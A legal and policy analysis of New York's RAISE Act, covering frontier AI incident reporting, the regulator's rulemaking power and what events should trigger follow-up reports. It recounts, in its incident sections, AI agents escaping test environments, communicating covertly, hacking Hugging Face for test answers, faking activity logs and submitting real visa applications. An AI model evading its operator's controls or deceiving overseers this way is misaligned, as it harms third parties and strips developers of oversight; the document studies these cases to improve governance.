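# Post-incident reports and the sharing of safety plans as additional duties for frontier AI developers

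## What developers must already report, and what New York could add

The Responsible AI Safety and Education Act (RAISE Act) is a New York State law that governs the companies building the most powerful artificial intelligence models. From 1 January 2027, when the law takes effect, these developers must report certain serious incidents to the state within days, and the largest must also publish an account of how they guard against catastrophe. The Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity, and Trust (DIGIT), part of the state's Department of Financial Services, will implement the law and can add reporting duties. The law's examples of what DIGIT could require include information after an incident, plans and protocols, and copies of the developers' safety frameworks. How much such additions would change depends on what the law already requires.

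### Who the law covers and which incidents count

The Act defines a frontier model by the computing power used to train it. Under the text of bill A. 9449, published by the New York State Senate, a frontier model is a foundation model (a general-purpose AI model trained on broad data) whose training took more than 10^26 computing operations. The total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning or reinforcement learning, so splitting the work into stages does not keep a model under the threshold.

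A frontier developer is any person, company or other body that has trained or begun to train such a model. If it and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the preceding calendar year, it is a large frontier developer and has additional duties. A business that only uses, hosts or builds on another company's model is not a frontier developer, as the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine notes in *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The Act applies only to models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in New York. It exempts academic research at the state's accredited colleges and universities.

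The central idea is catastrophic risk, which is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute, in one incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to over $1 billion in property damage. The incident must also involve the model doing one of three things: giving expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; acting without meaningful human oversight in a way that amounts to a cyberattack, or that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it; or evading the control of its developer or user. The definition excludes risks from information that the public can already get in much the same form from ordinary sources, and risks from lawful activity of the federal government. A fall in the value of a company's shares does not count as property damage.

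On this idea rests the critical safety incident, the event that a developer must report. There are four kinds:

- Someone gains access to a model's weights (the numbers, set in training, that determine its outputs), or alters or copies them, without authority, and death or bodily injury results. Thieves might copy the weights, strip out the safeguards and use the model to disable a hospital's computers, so that a patient dies.
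- A catastrophic risk comes true and does harm. A group might follow a model's expert instructions and release a pathogen that leaves 60 people seriously ill.
- People lose control of a model, and death or bodily injury follows. An AI agent (a model that acts on its own through software tools) running laboratory equipment might override a stop command and burn a technician.
- A model deceives its developer in order to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. This must happen outside a test designed to bring out such behaviour, and in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk. A model doing routine programming inside the company might falsify its activity logs to hide that it has copied its own weights to an outside server.

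Only deception of the developer can qualify before anyone has suffered harm.

### What the law already requires

Any frontier developer, large or not, must send DIGIT an initial report of a critical safety incident within 72 hours. Under section 1422 of the General Business Law (*Reporting*, New York State Senate, 2026), the report must include the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether the incident was related to internal use of a frontier model. If the developer sees an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, it must alert a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. Members of the public can submit reports through the same mechanism. DIGIT must review developers' reports and may review those from the public.

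These items require very little detail. In the hospital example, the company could file a complete report by writing only that intruders copied a model's weights on 3 March, that they used the copy in an attack in which a patient died, that the event therefore counts as a theft of weights resulting in death, and that it did not involve internal use.

The form has a separate line for internal use because a company's riskiest model may be one the public never sees. *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* (Narayan, 2026) notes that developers often run more advanced models internally, sometimes with fewer safeguards than their public products have. In the essay's example, from July 2026, OpenAI was testing the cyberattack skills of a group of agents, most of them instances of an unreleased research model, and had switched off the safeguards that normally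 block such activity. The agents found an unintended way to communicate with one another, worked together to reach the internet, and hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for others.

A large frontier developer must send DIGIT a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the developer proposes and DIGIT accepts. The developer does not have to send the assessment itself, including its methods and raw results.

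Large frontier developers must also write, follow and publish a frontier AI framework, which documents their technical and organisational protocols for assessing and reducing catastrophic risk. Bill A. 9449 lists ten topics it must cover, including the thresholds at which a model's capabilities count as dangerous, the mitigations that then apply, the use of outside assessors, the security of unreleased weights, and how the company identifies and responds to critical safety incidents. The framework must also deal with the risk that a model used internally will get around the company's oversight. The developer must review the framework every year and publish any materially changed version, with a justification, within 30 days of the change. It may redact the published text to protect such things as trade secrets and cybersecurity.

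Developers must also produce a transparency report for each new or substantially modified frontier model, on or before the day they deploy it. For most developers, this is a list of basic facts such as release date, supported languages and intended uses. Large frontier developers must add summaries of their catastrophic-risk assessments, the results, and the extent of outside evaluators' involvement. The reports describe a model at release, and this requirement does not oblige developers to follow up if something later goes wrong.

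California's law on the same subject, SB 53, has been in force since January 2026. New York's RAISE Act closely tracks it, as the law firm Alston & Bird noted when the governor signed the act. The Future of Privacy Forum, in its *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026), found that the two laws have the same scope except for a few extra qualifiers in New York's. The law firm Morrison Foerster, in *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*, identified two of these, one in the exemption for academic institutions and one in the territorial limit.

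| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |
| Frontier model | More than 10^26 operations | The same |
| Large frontier developer | More than $500 million in annual revenue | The same |
| Territorial limit | None stated | Models developed, deployed or operating at least partly in New York |
| Exemption for academic institutions | None stated | Yes |
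| Recipient of the initial report | Office of Emergency Services | DIGIT |
| Time for the initial report | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Power to add duties by rule | No broad power | Yes, under section 1429 |

The last row matters most for the future of these duties. Davis Wright Tremaine points out that California's officials lack a general power to turn what they learn from their first reports into further requirements. They would have to go back to the legislature. *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (Chip Dispatch, 2026) lists Illinois's SB 315 as starting in 2027, so a rule that New York adds may reach companies that are already adjusting to a third state's law.

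### The missing explanation

A company files its initial report early, when it may know that something happened but not why. Section 1422 permits a follow-up report but does not require one. A developer that discovers information after filing "may file an amended report", and the word "may" looks deliberate because the same subdivision uses "shall" for both the report to DIGIT and the urgent alert.

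Suppose the company in the hospital example investigates for two months and finds that the thieves used a former contractor's password and that nobody read an alert sent on the first night. It then changes its procedures. DIGIT and every other company with its own weights would want to know all of this, but the company is allowed to keep it to itself. The disclosure statement that large frontier developers must file with DIGIT names three company contacts, the first "responsible for receiving inquiries" from government. The Act sets no deadline for an answer and does not say how complete it must be.

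Two existing provisions narrow the gap slightly. A large frontier developer must comply with its own framework, which must describe how the company responds to critical safety incidents. If a company promises in its framework to send the state a causal analysis within 60 days, failing to do so breaks the law. But the company decides whether to make that promise, and can later withdraw it if it publishes a reason. The Act also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. That rule restricts what a developer can say if it chooses to explain an incident, but has little effect on one that files only the four required items and says nothing more.

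This also affects the legislature. From 1 January 2028 DIGIT must produce an annual report with anonymised, aggregated information about the incidents it has reviewed and any changes to the law it recommends. If it has only initial reports, it will be able to count incidents and sort them by kind and by whether they involved internal use, but it will have little information about which safeguards failed. Legislators would need that information to judge its recommendations.

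### How the 2025 bill became the 2026 text

An earlier version of the Act required more. State Senator Andrew Gounardes, who sponsored it with Assembly member Alex Bores, announced its passage in the Senate in Gounardes (2025), *Sen. Gounardes' AI Safety Bill Passes the State Senate*, dated 12 June. The bill centred on a document called a safety and security protocol. Under the text introduced in March 2025, which the New York State Senate also publishes, the protocol had to describe in detail how the developer tested a model for misuse and modification. It also had to state its requirements precisely enough for a third party to tell whether the company had followed them, and to make senior staff responsible for compliance.

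The law firm Hunton writes in *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act* that the June 2025 bill required large developers to publish a redacted copy of their safety protocol and to give the attorney general access to the full one on request. The reportable events were broader than they are now and included, according to the National Law Review, the theft or escape of model weights, a critical failure of technical or administrative controls, and unauthorised use of a model. The incident report had three required items, none of which covered internal use. Davis Wright Tremaine, in *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025), describes another duty, a yearly audit by an independent third party, with a summary report for the public and the state.

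Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill on 19 December 2025, eight days after President Trump issued an executive order against burdensome state AI laws. According to the law firm Davis Polk, she signed on the condition that the Assembly pass amendments, already agreed, that would bring the Act closer to California's law. In her memorandum, which Davis Wright Tremaine quotes, Hochul objected that the bill "would impose broad compliance obligations on large-scale models without adequate specificity". She signed the amendments on 27 March 2026.

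The amending bill repealed the 2025 article and replaced it. The new article drops the independent audit and replaces the safety and security protocol with the frontier AI framework. In the Cybersecurity Law Report's *Preparing for Compliance With the NY Raise Act*, Michael Borgia, a partner at Davis Wright Tremaine, sees many similarities between the two documents but finds more emphasis on risk assessment and mitigation in the framework. Three of the four kinds of reportable incident now require actual harm. The new article also adds the line on internal use, the quarterly summaries, and broad rulemaking power for an office inside the Department of Financial Services, which has written and enforced cybersecurity rules for almost a decade.

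A developer that opposed a new rule could argue from this history that the legislature deliberately removed demanding duties and that an office should not restore them by regulation. The argument has some force against a rule that restored the independent audit. It is much weaker against a rule that required follow-up reports or sharing protocols, because the rewrite that removed the old duties also added a section that includes post-incident information and "plans and protocols" among its examples.

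### Section 1429 and its two readings

That section is number 1429, *Rulemaking authority* (New York State Senate, 2026). It authorises DIGIT to adopt rules that implement the Act "as needed". DIGIT also "may consider additional reporting or publication requirements" for information beyond what the Act already requires. The examples given are "post-critical safety incident information, sharing plans and protocols" and a duty to send DIGIT the developers' frameworks.

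DIGIT may make such an addition only if it determines that the addition will "facilitate safety and transparency consistent with the underlying purpose of this article". Both aims are required, so a rule that served only one would be open to challenge. Transparency need not mean publication, however. In the findings opening bill A. 9449, the legislature called for timely and accurate information for "the government and the public", and described incident reporting as a way to keep public authorities informed of emerging risks. A confidential follow-up report to DIGIT fits that purpose. DIGIT would still be wise to explain its determination, since its power to make the addition depends on it.

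It makes more sense to read the two sentences together, so that DIGIT may adopt under the first the requirements it considers under the second. The section is headed "Rulemaking authority", and DIGIT could consider new requirements without a statute's permission. But no wording in the section settles the point, and "consider" is a weaker verb than one would expect in a grant of power. A developer could argue that the second sentence only invites DIGIT to think about new requirements and perhaps recommend them to the legislature in its annual report. It is clearer that the power is limited to requirements to report or publish information. A rule that ordered developers to install a shutdown switch, for instance, would need some other legal basis.

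The examples are harder to interpret, because their meaning depends on whether the comma after "incident information" is intentional. If it is, the list has three items: DIGIT may ask for information after a critical safety incident, require developers to share plans and protocols, and have frameworks sent to it. If the comma is a mistake, the first two items are a single item, meaning plans and protocols for sharing information after an incident.

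The practical difference is large. On the three-member reading, the company in the hospital example would file an account of how the thieves got in and what it had changed since. It could also have to hand over working documents, such as its incident-response plan or test procedures, even if it had never had an incident. The section does not name the recipient. "To the office" follows only the words about frameworks, so the documents might go to DIGIT, other authorities or even other developers.

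Under the merged reading, the company would write a new document in advance, setting out who informs DIGIT when weights are stolen, which other companies and customers to warn, what the warning should contain and which channel to use. The example would then not cover an account of the particular theft or the company's existing safety documents.

Ordinary usage favours the merged reading. "Information sharing" is a stock phrase in cybersecurity, and "post-critical safety incident information" is awkward alone in a list. "Sharing" is also awkward between two nouns.

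The punctuation supports the opposite reading. The comma appears in both the bill and the current official text, though the official text presumably copies the bill and so adds little evidence. The comma after "protocols" is stronger evidence, because it suits a list of three and is unnecessary in a list of two. Still, the drafters were not careful with commas. Section 1422 directs DIGIT to "produce a report, that includes the following", where the comma is superfluous.

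The wording used during the bill's history also supports the three-member reading. In 2025 the developer's main safety document was called a "protocol", and "plan" was the everyday word for it. Gounardes publicly described the bill as requiring developers to have a "safety plan", and the New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law* calls the frameworks "plans". Legislators who spoke this way could naturally write "plans and protocols" to mean safety documents. But the list later mentions frameworks separately, so "plans and protocols" would be redundant if it meant only frameworks. It should therefore refer to something else, most plausibly the working documents behind or beyond the published framework.

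On balance, the three-member reading is better. The choice matters less than it might seem, because the examples follow the words "including but not limited to". Under either reading, DIGIT could require follow-up reports, existing safety documents, advance plans for sharing information, or all of them, as long as each is a requirement to report or publish information and meets the condition on safety and transparency. The merged reading would remove the express mention of post-incident information, which is the easiest answer to a developer that denied DIGIT's power to require follow-up reports. A careful rule-writer would base a follow-up duty on the general words and cite the example as support.

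The third example is the most modest. Large frontier developers must already publish their frameworks, so a rule that made them send DIGIT the same text would give it a dated copy and save it from having to download one. The rule would add more if it required developers to include the passages they had redacted.

DIGIT could also ask for a little more information without relying on section 1429. Section 1422 requires it to set up a reporting mechanism that "includes" the four items, which sets a minimum for the form and does not clearly forbid further questions. DIGIT could add an optional field for the suspected cause or for when the developer expects to know more. A developer probably would not break the law by leaving such a field blank, so a binding duty to explain an incident needs a rule.

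### Where DIGIT stands

The office that would write such a rule is very new. Hochul announced its first full-time employee in September 2026 (Spangler, 2026, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*). Marc Gilman, a technology lawyer and former head of compliance at the AI security company Theta Lake, became deputy director to oversee the rollout of the Act. Hochul also said the state could look into safeguards such as a "kill switch" for AI systems.

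DIGIT opened its registration portal on 10 November, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026). Large frontier developers must register there by 1 January 2027, and they fund DIGIT through assessments that the Department of Financial Services divides among them. On 17 November, Attorney General Letitia James announced her own unit to pursue violations of the Act and other AI safety laws. She chose Cristy Phillips, a former special counsel in her office, to lead the unit, which was still hiring staff.

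There is less information about the additional duties. According to Spangler, DIGIT's work is to handle registration, receive incident reports and quarterly risk assessments, and write annual reports with recommendations for changing the Act. EconoTimes covers registration, incident reporting and enforcement. Neither account mentions a proposed rule under section 1429.

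## Which events should trigger a follow-up report

A duty to explain incidents covers only the events that the law counts as incidents. If DIGIT required a follow-up report after every critical safety incident but kept the current definition, very few events would trigger one. Three of the four kinds of incident require actual harm, and the fourth requires deception that shows materially increased catastrophic risk. At the end of November, Fischer and Presta (2026) wrote in *AI Goes Off Script* that no breakout by an AI agent had so far clearly met the definition. A follow-up rule with this trigger would probably have produced no reports in 2026, even though agents from several companies broke into other people's systems that year.

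The July 2026 breach of Hugging Face has the fullest public record of these cases, and the state, European and federal definitions classify it differently.

### What happened at Hugging Face

According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company spent May and June training several research models that it did not plan to release. Many of the training environments gave the agents no access to the internet or to each other. But on 12 May one agent left a note for others on an internal server, which gradually became a message board, and on 26 May an agent reached the internet. An internal team saw some of this in late May, but the managers who later dealt with the problem did not know about the message board.

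On 4 July the agents' activity overloaded and crashed the server. OpenAI opened a security investigation the next day, repaired the server and resumed testing how well its models could attack software. By 8 July the agents were exchanging messages and reaching the internet again. Between 10 and 12 July they broke into Hugging Face, looking for the answers to the test. They ran commands on dozens of its servers, took full control of one, and obtained limited private data and credentials for the company's messaging platform. Over the following week they also gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's own research clusters. An OpenAI security alert went off on 19 July. Staff made the connection to Hugging Face on 20 July, and OpenAI announced it the next day.

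Hugging Face had already detected the intrusion but did not know whose agents were responsible. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), dated 16 July, described unauthorised access to a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials. The company found no sign of tampering with the public models and datasets it hosts, and it informed law enforcement. OpenAI (2026) later added that the agents had also got into four accounts on four other services.

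The unreleased research model carried out most of the attack. Agents built on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released on 9 July, repeated part of it and copied some private test data into a public dataset. The San Francisco news site Mission Local reports that around 1,200 agents found the message board and 700 of them joined the attack. It also reports that METR, a research organisation that investigated the models' behaviour, found that agents had faked parts of their activity logs. Nobody was hurt, and the financial damage was limited.

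### The incident under the state laws

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act define a critical safety incident in the same words, so the same analysis applies to both, although the New York law was not yet in force. The incident caused no injury and nothing near $1 billion in damage, so only the deception category could apply. In July, Arnold and Llerena (2026) examined whether the incident fit that category in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* and found each step of the analysis uncertain.

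One requirement is that the model used deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert controls or monitoring. In July it was unclear whether the agents had tried to hide anything or had just used every available means to finish the task. METR's finding about the faked logs, published on 26 August, makes it much easier to show that this requirement is met.

The deception must also have happened outside an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior". This exception covers only tests designed to find out whether models would deceive their developer, and OpenAI's test was meant to bring out skill at attacking software in a closed environment. The public broadcaster KQED therefore overstated the exception when it reported that California's law expressly excludes the kind of safety test OpenAI was running.

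The hardest element to meet is that the behaviour must demonstrate materially increased catastrophic risk. Arnold and Llerena thought a theft of test answers too remote from mass injury or a billion dollars in damage. One can argue otherwise, because the statutory definition of catastrophic risk includes cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight and models that evade their developer's control, and both happened here on a small scale. OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot" for the company and the world.

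Jonathan Snow, a deputy director in the California Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES), took the narrow view, telling a legislative hearing on 10 August that the hack "did not meet the threshold" for a report. He spoke sixteen days before METR published its findings, so his answer does not settle how the law applies to the evidence now available. The think tank IAPS also judged, in *The OpenAI/Hugging Face Incident*, that the incident likely fell below the thresholds of the California, New York and Illinois laws.

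Whether a model was deceptive can be uncertain enough for a company to defend a decision not to report, which is a weakness in any trigger. New York's 72-hour reporting period starts only when the developer determines that a critical safety incident has occurred or learns enough to reasonably believe that one has. A developer that is still unsure whether its model was deceptive can say the period has not started. Arnold and Llerena point out that establishing deception or increased risk requires the kind of information that a report is supposed to produce.

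The research model could also fall outside the law altogether for two reasons. First, it may be too small. OpenAI describes it as comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, but the public record does not confirm that its training passed 10^26 operations. Second, the RAISE Act does not cover models that a company trains and runs entirely in other states, however dangerous they may be, although agents that broke into a server in New York might count as "operating" there.

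### The EU rule and the element of luck

The EU AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the AI Office, which is part of the European Commission. An incident is serious if it directly or indirectly leads to one of these results:

- the death of a person, or serious harm to a person's health;
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
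- a breach of obligations under EU law that protect fundamental rights;
- serious harm to property or the environment.

One death is enough to meet the EU definition, whereas the American state laws' definition of catastrophic risk starts at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. The EU definition still fits the Hugging Face case badly. Hannes Bastians and Maarten Herbosch write that only harm to property could plausibly apply, and "property" here seems to mean physical objects (*The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky*, Lawfare, October 2026, reproduced on the website of the legal research group LawAI). New York's Act is wider on this one point because it defines property as "tangible or intangible".

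The mismatch arose because legislators wrote the definition for AI systems with a particular purpose, such as sorting job applications, and did not adapt it when they added a chapter on general-purpose models after ChatGPT appeared. The Commission has tried to fix this in its guidelines by interpreting "serious incident" to include serious cybersecurity breaches related to a model or its physical infrastructure. The Code of Practice, a voluntary document that OpenAI signed, has similar wording, but neither the guidelines nor the Code binds companies or courts.

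OpenAI reported the incident to the AI Office, but Bastians and Herbosch argue that luck played a large part in this. The Act essentially applies to models that a provider has placed on the EU market, and the research model behind most of the attack was never meant for any market. The clearest ground for a report was the involvement of GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had released only a day or so before the agents began targeting Hugging Face. Once a released model was involved, the report had to cover every model that played a significant part. If OpenAI had been testing only the research model, it could have argued that the Act did not apply.

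The phrase "cybersecurity breach" is also ambiguous. It might cover only attacks on a model. But the guidelines give the example of self-exfiltration, in which a model copies its own weights out of a secure environment, and the two authors infer that a model can also be the attacker. They add that the duty exists to keep the regulator informed of systemic risks, so a court should interpret it in light of that purpose. Their broader reading is the better one, but until a court or new guidelines confirm it, a provider's lawyers could reasonably advise the opposite.

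Two earlier incidents, which came to light only afterwards, support their concern. In May 2026, OpenAI agents flooded RubyGems, a public registry of software packages, with hundreds of packages, some of which attempted to steal users' credentials. OpenAI did not report this to the AI Office, and it has not said whether it reported a June breach of an Australian government health portal. These cases show that the AI Office cannot count on hearing of every such incident. They do not prove that the wording of the definition was to blame, since a company may fail to report for other reasons, such as slow detection. According to Fischer and Presta, the AI Office found OpenAI's disclosure insufficient and opened an investigation.

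### The federal definitions

Congress has not defined an AI incident in law, as Axios' *Scoop* (2026) noted in September. In October, the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency published a definition in voluntary guidance. Hoefer (2026) describes the definition in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*.

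A control incident happens when an AI agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed, and those actions compromise the policies, controls or security measures that its operator set up to limit the task or preserve human oversight. An event can qualify even if it causes no harm and affects nobody outside the company. The definition excludes cases where an adversary caused the behaviour, for example by hiding instructions in a web page that the agent reads. The AI system is the source of a control incident, while a computer system or its information is the target of an ordinary cybersecurity incident, so a single event can be both.

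Hoefer gives a mild example. Anthropic was testing whether a model could fill in a practice copy of a US government form. When the practice page failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted 20 incomplete visa applications between May and August 2026. Although the model had not hacked anything and the department processed none of the applications, it had left the practice environment for a live government service.

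The Hugging Face breach is clearly a control incident. The agents influenced one another, but no outsider directed them. The agent that reached the internet on 26 May had arguably caused a control incident already, since OpenAI had deliberately withheld that access. The only doubt is whether a single connection was "significant". A reporting duty based on this definition could therefore have applied more than six weeks before the agents entered Hugging Face's systems.

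The guidance defines a control near miss as an event that did not become a control incident but created a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of one. An agent that searches its environment for a way out and fails is a better example than the breach, which went well past a near miss. OpenAI's later review found that this kind of probing became more common during a training run that contributed to the research model.

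| Definition | Legal status | Does the Hugging Face incident qualify? | Deciding point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical safety incident, SB 53 | Binding, in force in July 2026 | Probably not; state officials said no | No injury, and a disputed link to catastrophic risk |
| Critical safety incident, RAISE Act | Binding from 1 January 2027 | Probably not | The same, plus the territorial limit |
| Serious incident, wording of the EU AI Act | Binding, in force in July 2026 | Probably not | No physical damage to property |
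| Serious incident, as the Commission reads it | Non-binding guidelines | Probably yes | A serious cybersecurity breach involving a released model |
| Control incident, federal guidance | Voluntary, published October 2026 | Yes | Agents overcame the limits their operator had set |
| Control near miss, federal guidance | Voluntary, published October 2026 | No | The limits actually failed |

### What a wider trigger would catch, and at what cost

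Whether an event is a near miss depends on how "incident" is defined. The whole Hugging Face breach was a near miss under New York's definition. Under the federal guidance it was an incident, and the near misses were the failed attempts that came before it. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) compares the main definitions and lists the boundary between an incident and a near miss as unsolved. A rule that only required developers to "report near misses" would leave each company to draw that boundary for itself.

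#### Harm only

The least burdensome option is to require follow-up reports only after actual harm. DIGIT would receive very few, and each would concern something that clearly mattered. Arnold and Llerena object that a law limited to mass harm would give the government little information it didn't already have. That criticism is stronger for initial reports than for follow-up reports, because the developer may be the only one who knows why a disaster happened, even when everyone knows that it did.

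The main problem is that the explanation comes too late to prevent the harm. Lowering the threshold for a report would help somewhat. LawAI has proposed that California cover any death, serious injury or substantial property damage to which a model materially contributes, if the harm arises in one of the areas of catastrophic risk or through automated AI research. This would add few reports. It might cover the Hugging Face breach if the cost of rebuilding servers counted as substantial damage, but it would not cover the visa applications.

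#### Harm and near misses

Hoefer writes that near misses can reveal what repeatedly comes close to failing, whereas an accident shows what failed once. Sidhu and colleagues note that mature high-risk fields track near misses as part of their systems for detecting trouble, and that AI has no widely adopted equivalent. *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, from the think tank GovAI, puts near misses first among its recommendations for mandatory reporting.

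OpenAI's chronology is the best evidence for this view. The company had weeks of warning, but the warning did not reach the people who needed it. But a duty to report events that create a foreseeable risk might well have failed here, because it depends on someone recognising the risk. Some staff had seen the agents' messages in May, yet OpenAI says that in early July it did not yet understand their broader implications. A duty to report any agent that reaches the internet without permission would have been much harder to overlook.

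Voluntary disclosure is the usual alternative. Neely (2026) gives a good example in *Incident reports as the practical AI regulator*. In October, the evaluation firm Trajectory Labs set AI agents an impossible task and told them never to give up. The agents probed the live website of Epoch AI, a research organisation, and impersonated its staff. No harm followed, and both organisations published detailed accounts that no regulator had required. Neely concludes that they were candid because each was certain the other would publish.

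That pressure exists only when another party is involved. Hugging Face would have disclosed its breach whatever OpenAI did. A near miss inside a single company has no outside witness, so voluntary disclosure is least reliable for the events that a near-miss rule is meant to reveal.

The main argument against such a rule is that it would produce too many reports. Automated monitoring already produces more alerts than staff can easily sort, according to Sidhu and colleagues, and the burden grows as AI systems grow. DIGIT, which has only begun to hire, would have to read whatever the companies sent. It could charge large developers, which pay its costs, for more staff, but it would still learn little from trivial reports.

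Rules that unintentionally discourage voluntary reporting could also leave both government and industry less informed, according to UVA Darden's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Shows Why Rapid Disclosure Matters for AI Governance* (2026). A company that monitors its agents closely will find more near misses than one that does not, so its record will look worse. It may also fear that a candid report will become evidence in a lawsuit. LawAI proposes requiring developers to maintain reasonable procedures for detecting incidents, so that they cannot defend themselves by saying they did not look. Even good automated procedures would miss some incidents. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of cloud services for generative AI in which humans, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of the incidents.

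Thallam (2026) argues in *With Mythos, a Fable as Old as Time* that the recent failures came from faulty test environments, which companies could have prevented by following years-old cybersecurity standards. If so, many near-miss reports would teach the industry only what it should already know. But a regulator would still have good reason to want to know if leading developers were repeatedly ignoring those standards, and Thallam accepts that Congress could plausibly set up an incident reporting system.

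Near misses are worth collecting, but reporting them should take little effort. A full causal investigation of each one would take engineers away from fixing the problems. A short entry in a periodic list would preserve most of the value, which lies mainly in patterns across near misses. Arnold and Llerena suggest letting companies aggregate and anonymise reports, which would also remove part of their incentive not to look for near misses.

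#### Any loss of control

A trigger based on loss of control that doesn't require injury would cover the Hugging Face breach and the visa applications. It would also cover an event OpenAI described on 20 July, the day before it announced its part in the breach. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reports that the company had paused an unreleased model after it escaped its test environment and posted to GitHub, a site for sharing code.

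The state laws use the phrase "loss of control" without defining it, and Arnold and Llerena warn that it is hard to prove. The federal definition of a control incident is a better basis because it refers to limits that the operator set, which a company can check. The weak part of that definition is the word "significant". Models often cheat on tests in small ways, such as looking up an answer they were supposed to work out, and OpenAI says that most such behaviour is simple shortcuts. If every forbidden search counted as a loss of control, one training run could generate more reports than DIGIT could read.

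How incidents are counted matters almost as much as the threshold for reporting them. Hugging Face's log of the attack contained more than 17,000 events, and the agents' activity ran from May to July. A developer could describe this activity as one incident or as thousands. A sensible rule would treat a connected series of events as one incident, for which the developer would file one report and update it as it learned more.

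A trigger based on loss of control would also miss a foreign government's theft of a model's weights if nobody was injured, because no AI system would have escaped anyone's control. Such a theft is one of the events a safety regulator would most want explained, so the rule needs a separate entry for stolen weights.

#### Training, testing and internal use

The remaining option is to define triggers by where an event happens, whatever its severity. GovAI recommends covering incidents during training, evaluation and internal use. This would be a major change for the EU, whose rule may not cover models that never reach the market. It would change less in New York, because the RAISE Act's definition of a frontier model does not depend on release and the initial report must already state whether internal use was involved. The Hugging Face breach probably falls outside the Act because nobody was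 hurt, and that would not change if a released model had acted alone.

New York's law is unclear about tests. Developers deliberately provoke dangerous behaviour in order to measure it, often with safeguards switched off. If they had to report every time they succeeded, the companies that tested most thoroughly would file the most reports, and some would test less. Behaviour should therefore be exempt from reporting if the test was designed to bring it out and it stays inside the test environment. An agent's escape from that environment should not be exempt, whatever the test's purpose, because the test was not meant to allow it.

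Reporting is more complicated when an outside firm tests the model. Fischer and Presta recount that Google's Gemini broke into three companies during a test run by another laboratory. The RAISE Act places the duty to report on frontier developers alone, but the duty covers any critical safety incident "pertaining to" their models. A testing firm such as Trajectory Labs would not have to report to DIGIT, but the model's developer would once it learned of a qualifying event. A wider trigger would therefore work better if developers' contracts required testers to tell them about incidents promptly.

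#### A list of events

The most workable trigger is a short list of events that a company can observe without first deciding how dangerous they were. LawAI's proposal for California, for example, would require reports of the theft of unreleased weights, a model's circumvention of its developer's controls, an autonomous cyberattack, and damage to critical infrastructure, whether or not anyone is harmed. Bastians and Herbosch would make near misses reportable in the EU only where they indicate a material increase in systemic risk. This would reduce the number of reports, but companies would again have to judge how dangerous an event was, which is what made the Hugging Face case so uncertain under the state laws.

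Even LawAI's list may be too broad for a follow-up report, because "circumvention of controls" could include trivial cheating. Arnold and Llerena suggest that lawmakers use broad categories for light duties and narrow ones for more onerous disclosures. On that approach, New York could require a full follow-up report when someone takes model weights, when an agent reaches a system outside the environment its developer confined it to, or when serious harm occurs. Lesser events would go into the periodic list, and DIGIT could ask for more about any that stood out. Under this rule, OpenAI would have owed a full report on the first unauthorised internet access in May, and a line or two in the list on agents that looked for a way out and failed.

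### Whether DIGIT can widen the trigger itself

DIGIT cannot change the definition of a critical safety incident, which the legislature set in section 1420 of the Act. It can cover more events by rule in two other ways, one of which is fairly safe.

The safer course is to interpret the Act's existing words. Section 1429 authorises rules to implement the Act. DIGIT could state that falsifying activity logs is a deceptive technique, that a test of hacking skill is not "designed to elicit" deception, and that an autonomous attack on an outside company's systems ordinarily demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk. The European Commission did something similar with its guidelines, but DIGIT could issue its interpretation as a binding regulation. A court could still reject a reading that strained the text, and no interpretation could remove the requirement of death or bodily injury from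 the categories that contain it. An agent that broke out without deceiving anyone would still not be covered.

The bolder course is to create a separate duty, with its own name and list of events, under the power to consider additional reporting requirements. The general wording of section 1429 is broad enough to allow this, since it refers to information that facilitates safety and transparency. The legislature's findings also help, because they look ahead to harm that has not yet happened. In the text published by the New York State Senate, they describe incident reporting as a way for the government to monitor effectively whether advanced capabilities emerge that "may pose a threat to the public".

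A developer would have good counterarguments. The example in section 1429 is "post-critical safety incident information", which assumes that a critical safety incident has occurred. The legislature also replaced a wider trigger with California's narrower definition in the 2026 text. San Francisco Public Press' *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line* reported that the earlier New York bill covered events that gave "demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm". A spokesman for Senator Gounardes confirmed that these could include events that had not yet led to harm. The Act also requires DIGIT to recommend updates to the law each year, which suggests that the legislature expected to make large changes itself.

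These arguments are weaker against a modest duty, such as a quarterly list of control incidents, than against requiring full investigations of events that the legislature chose to leave out. Once the Act is in force, large frontier developers will have to send DIGIT regular summaries of their assessments of risk from internal use, so a list of incidents and near misses would be a natural addition.

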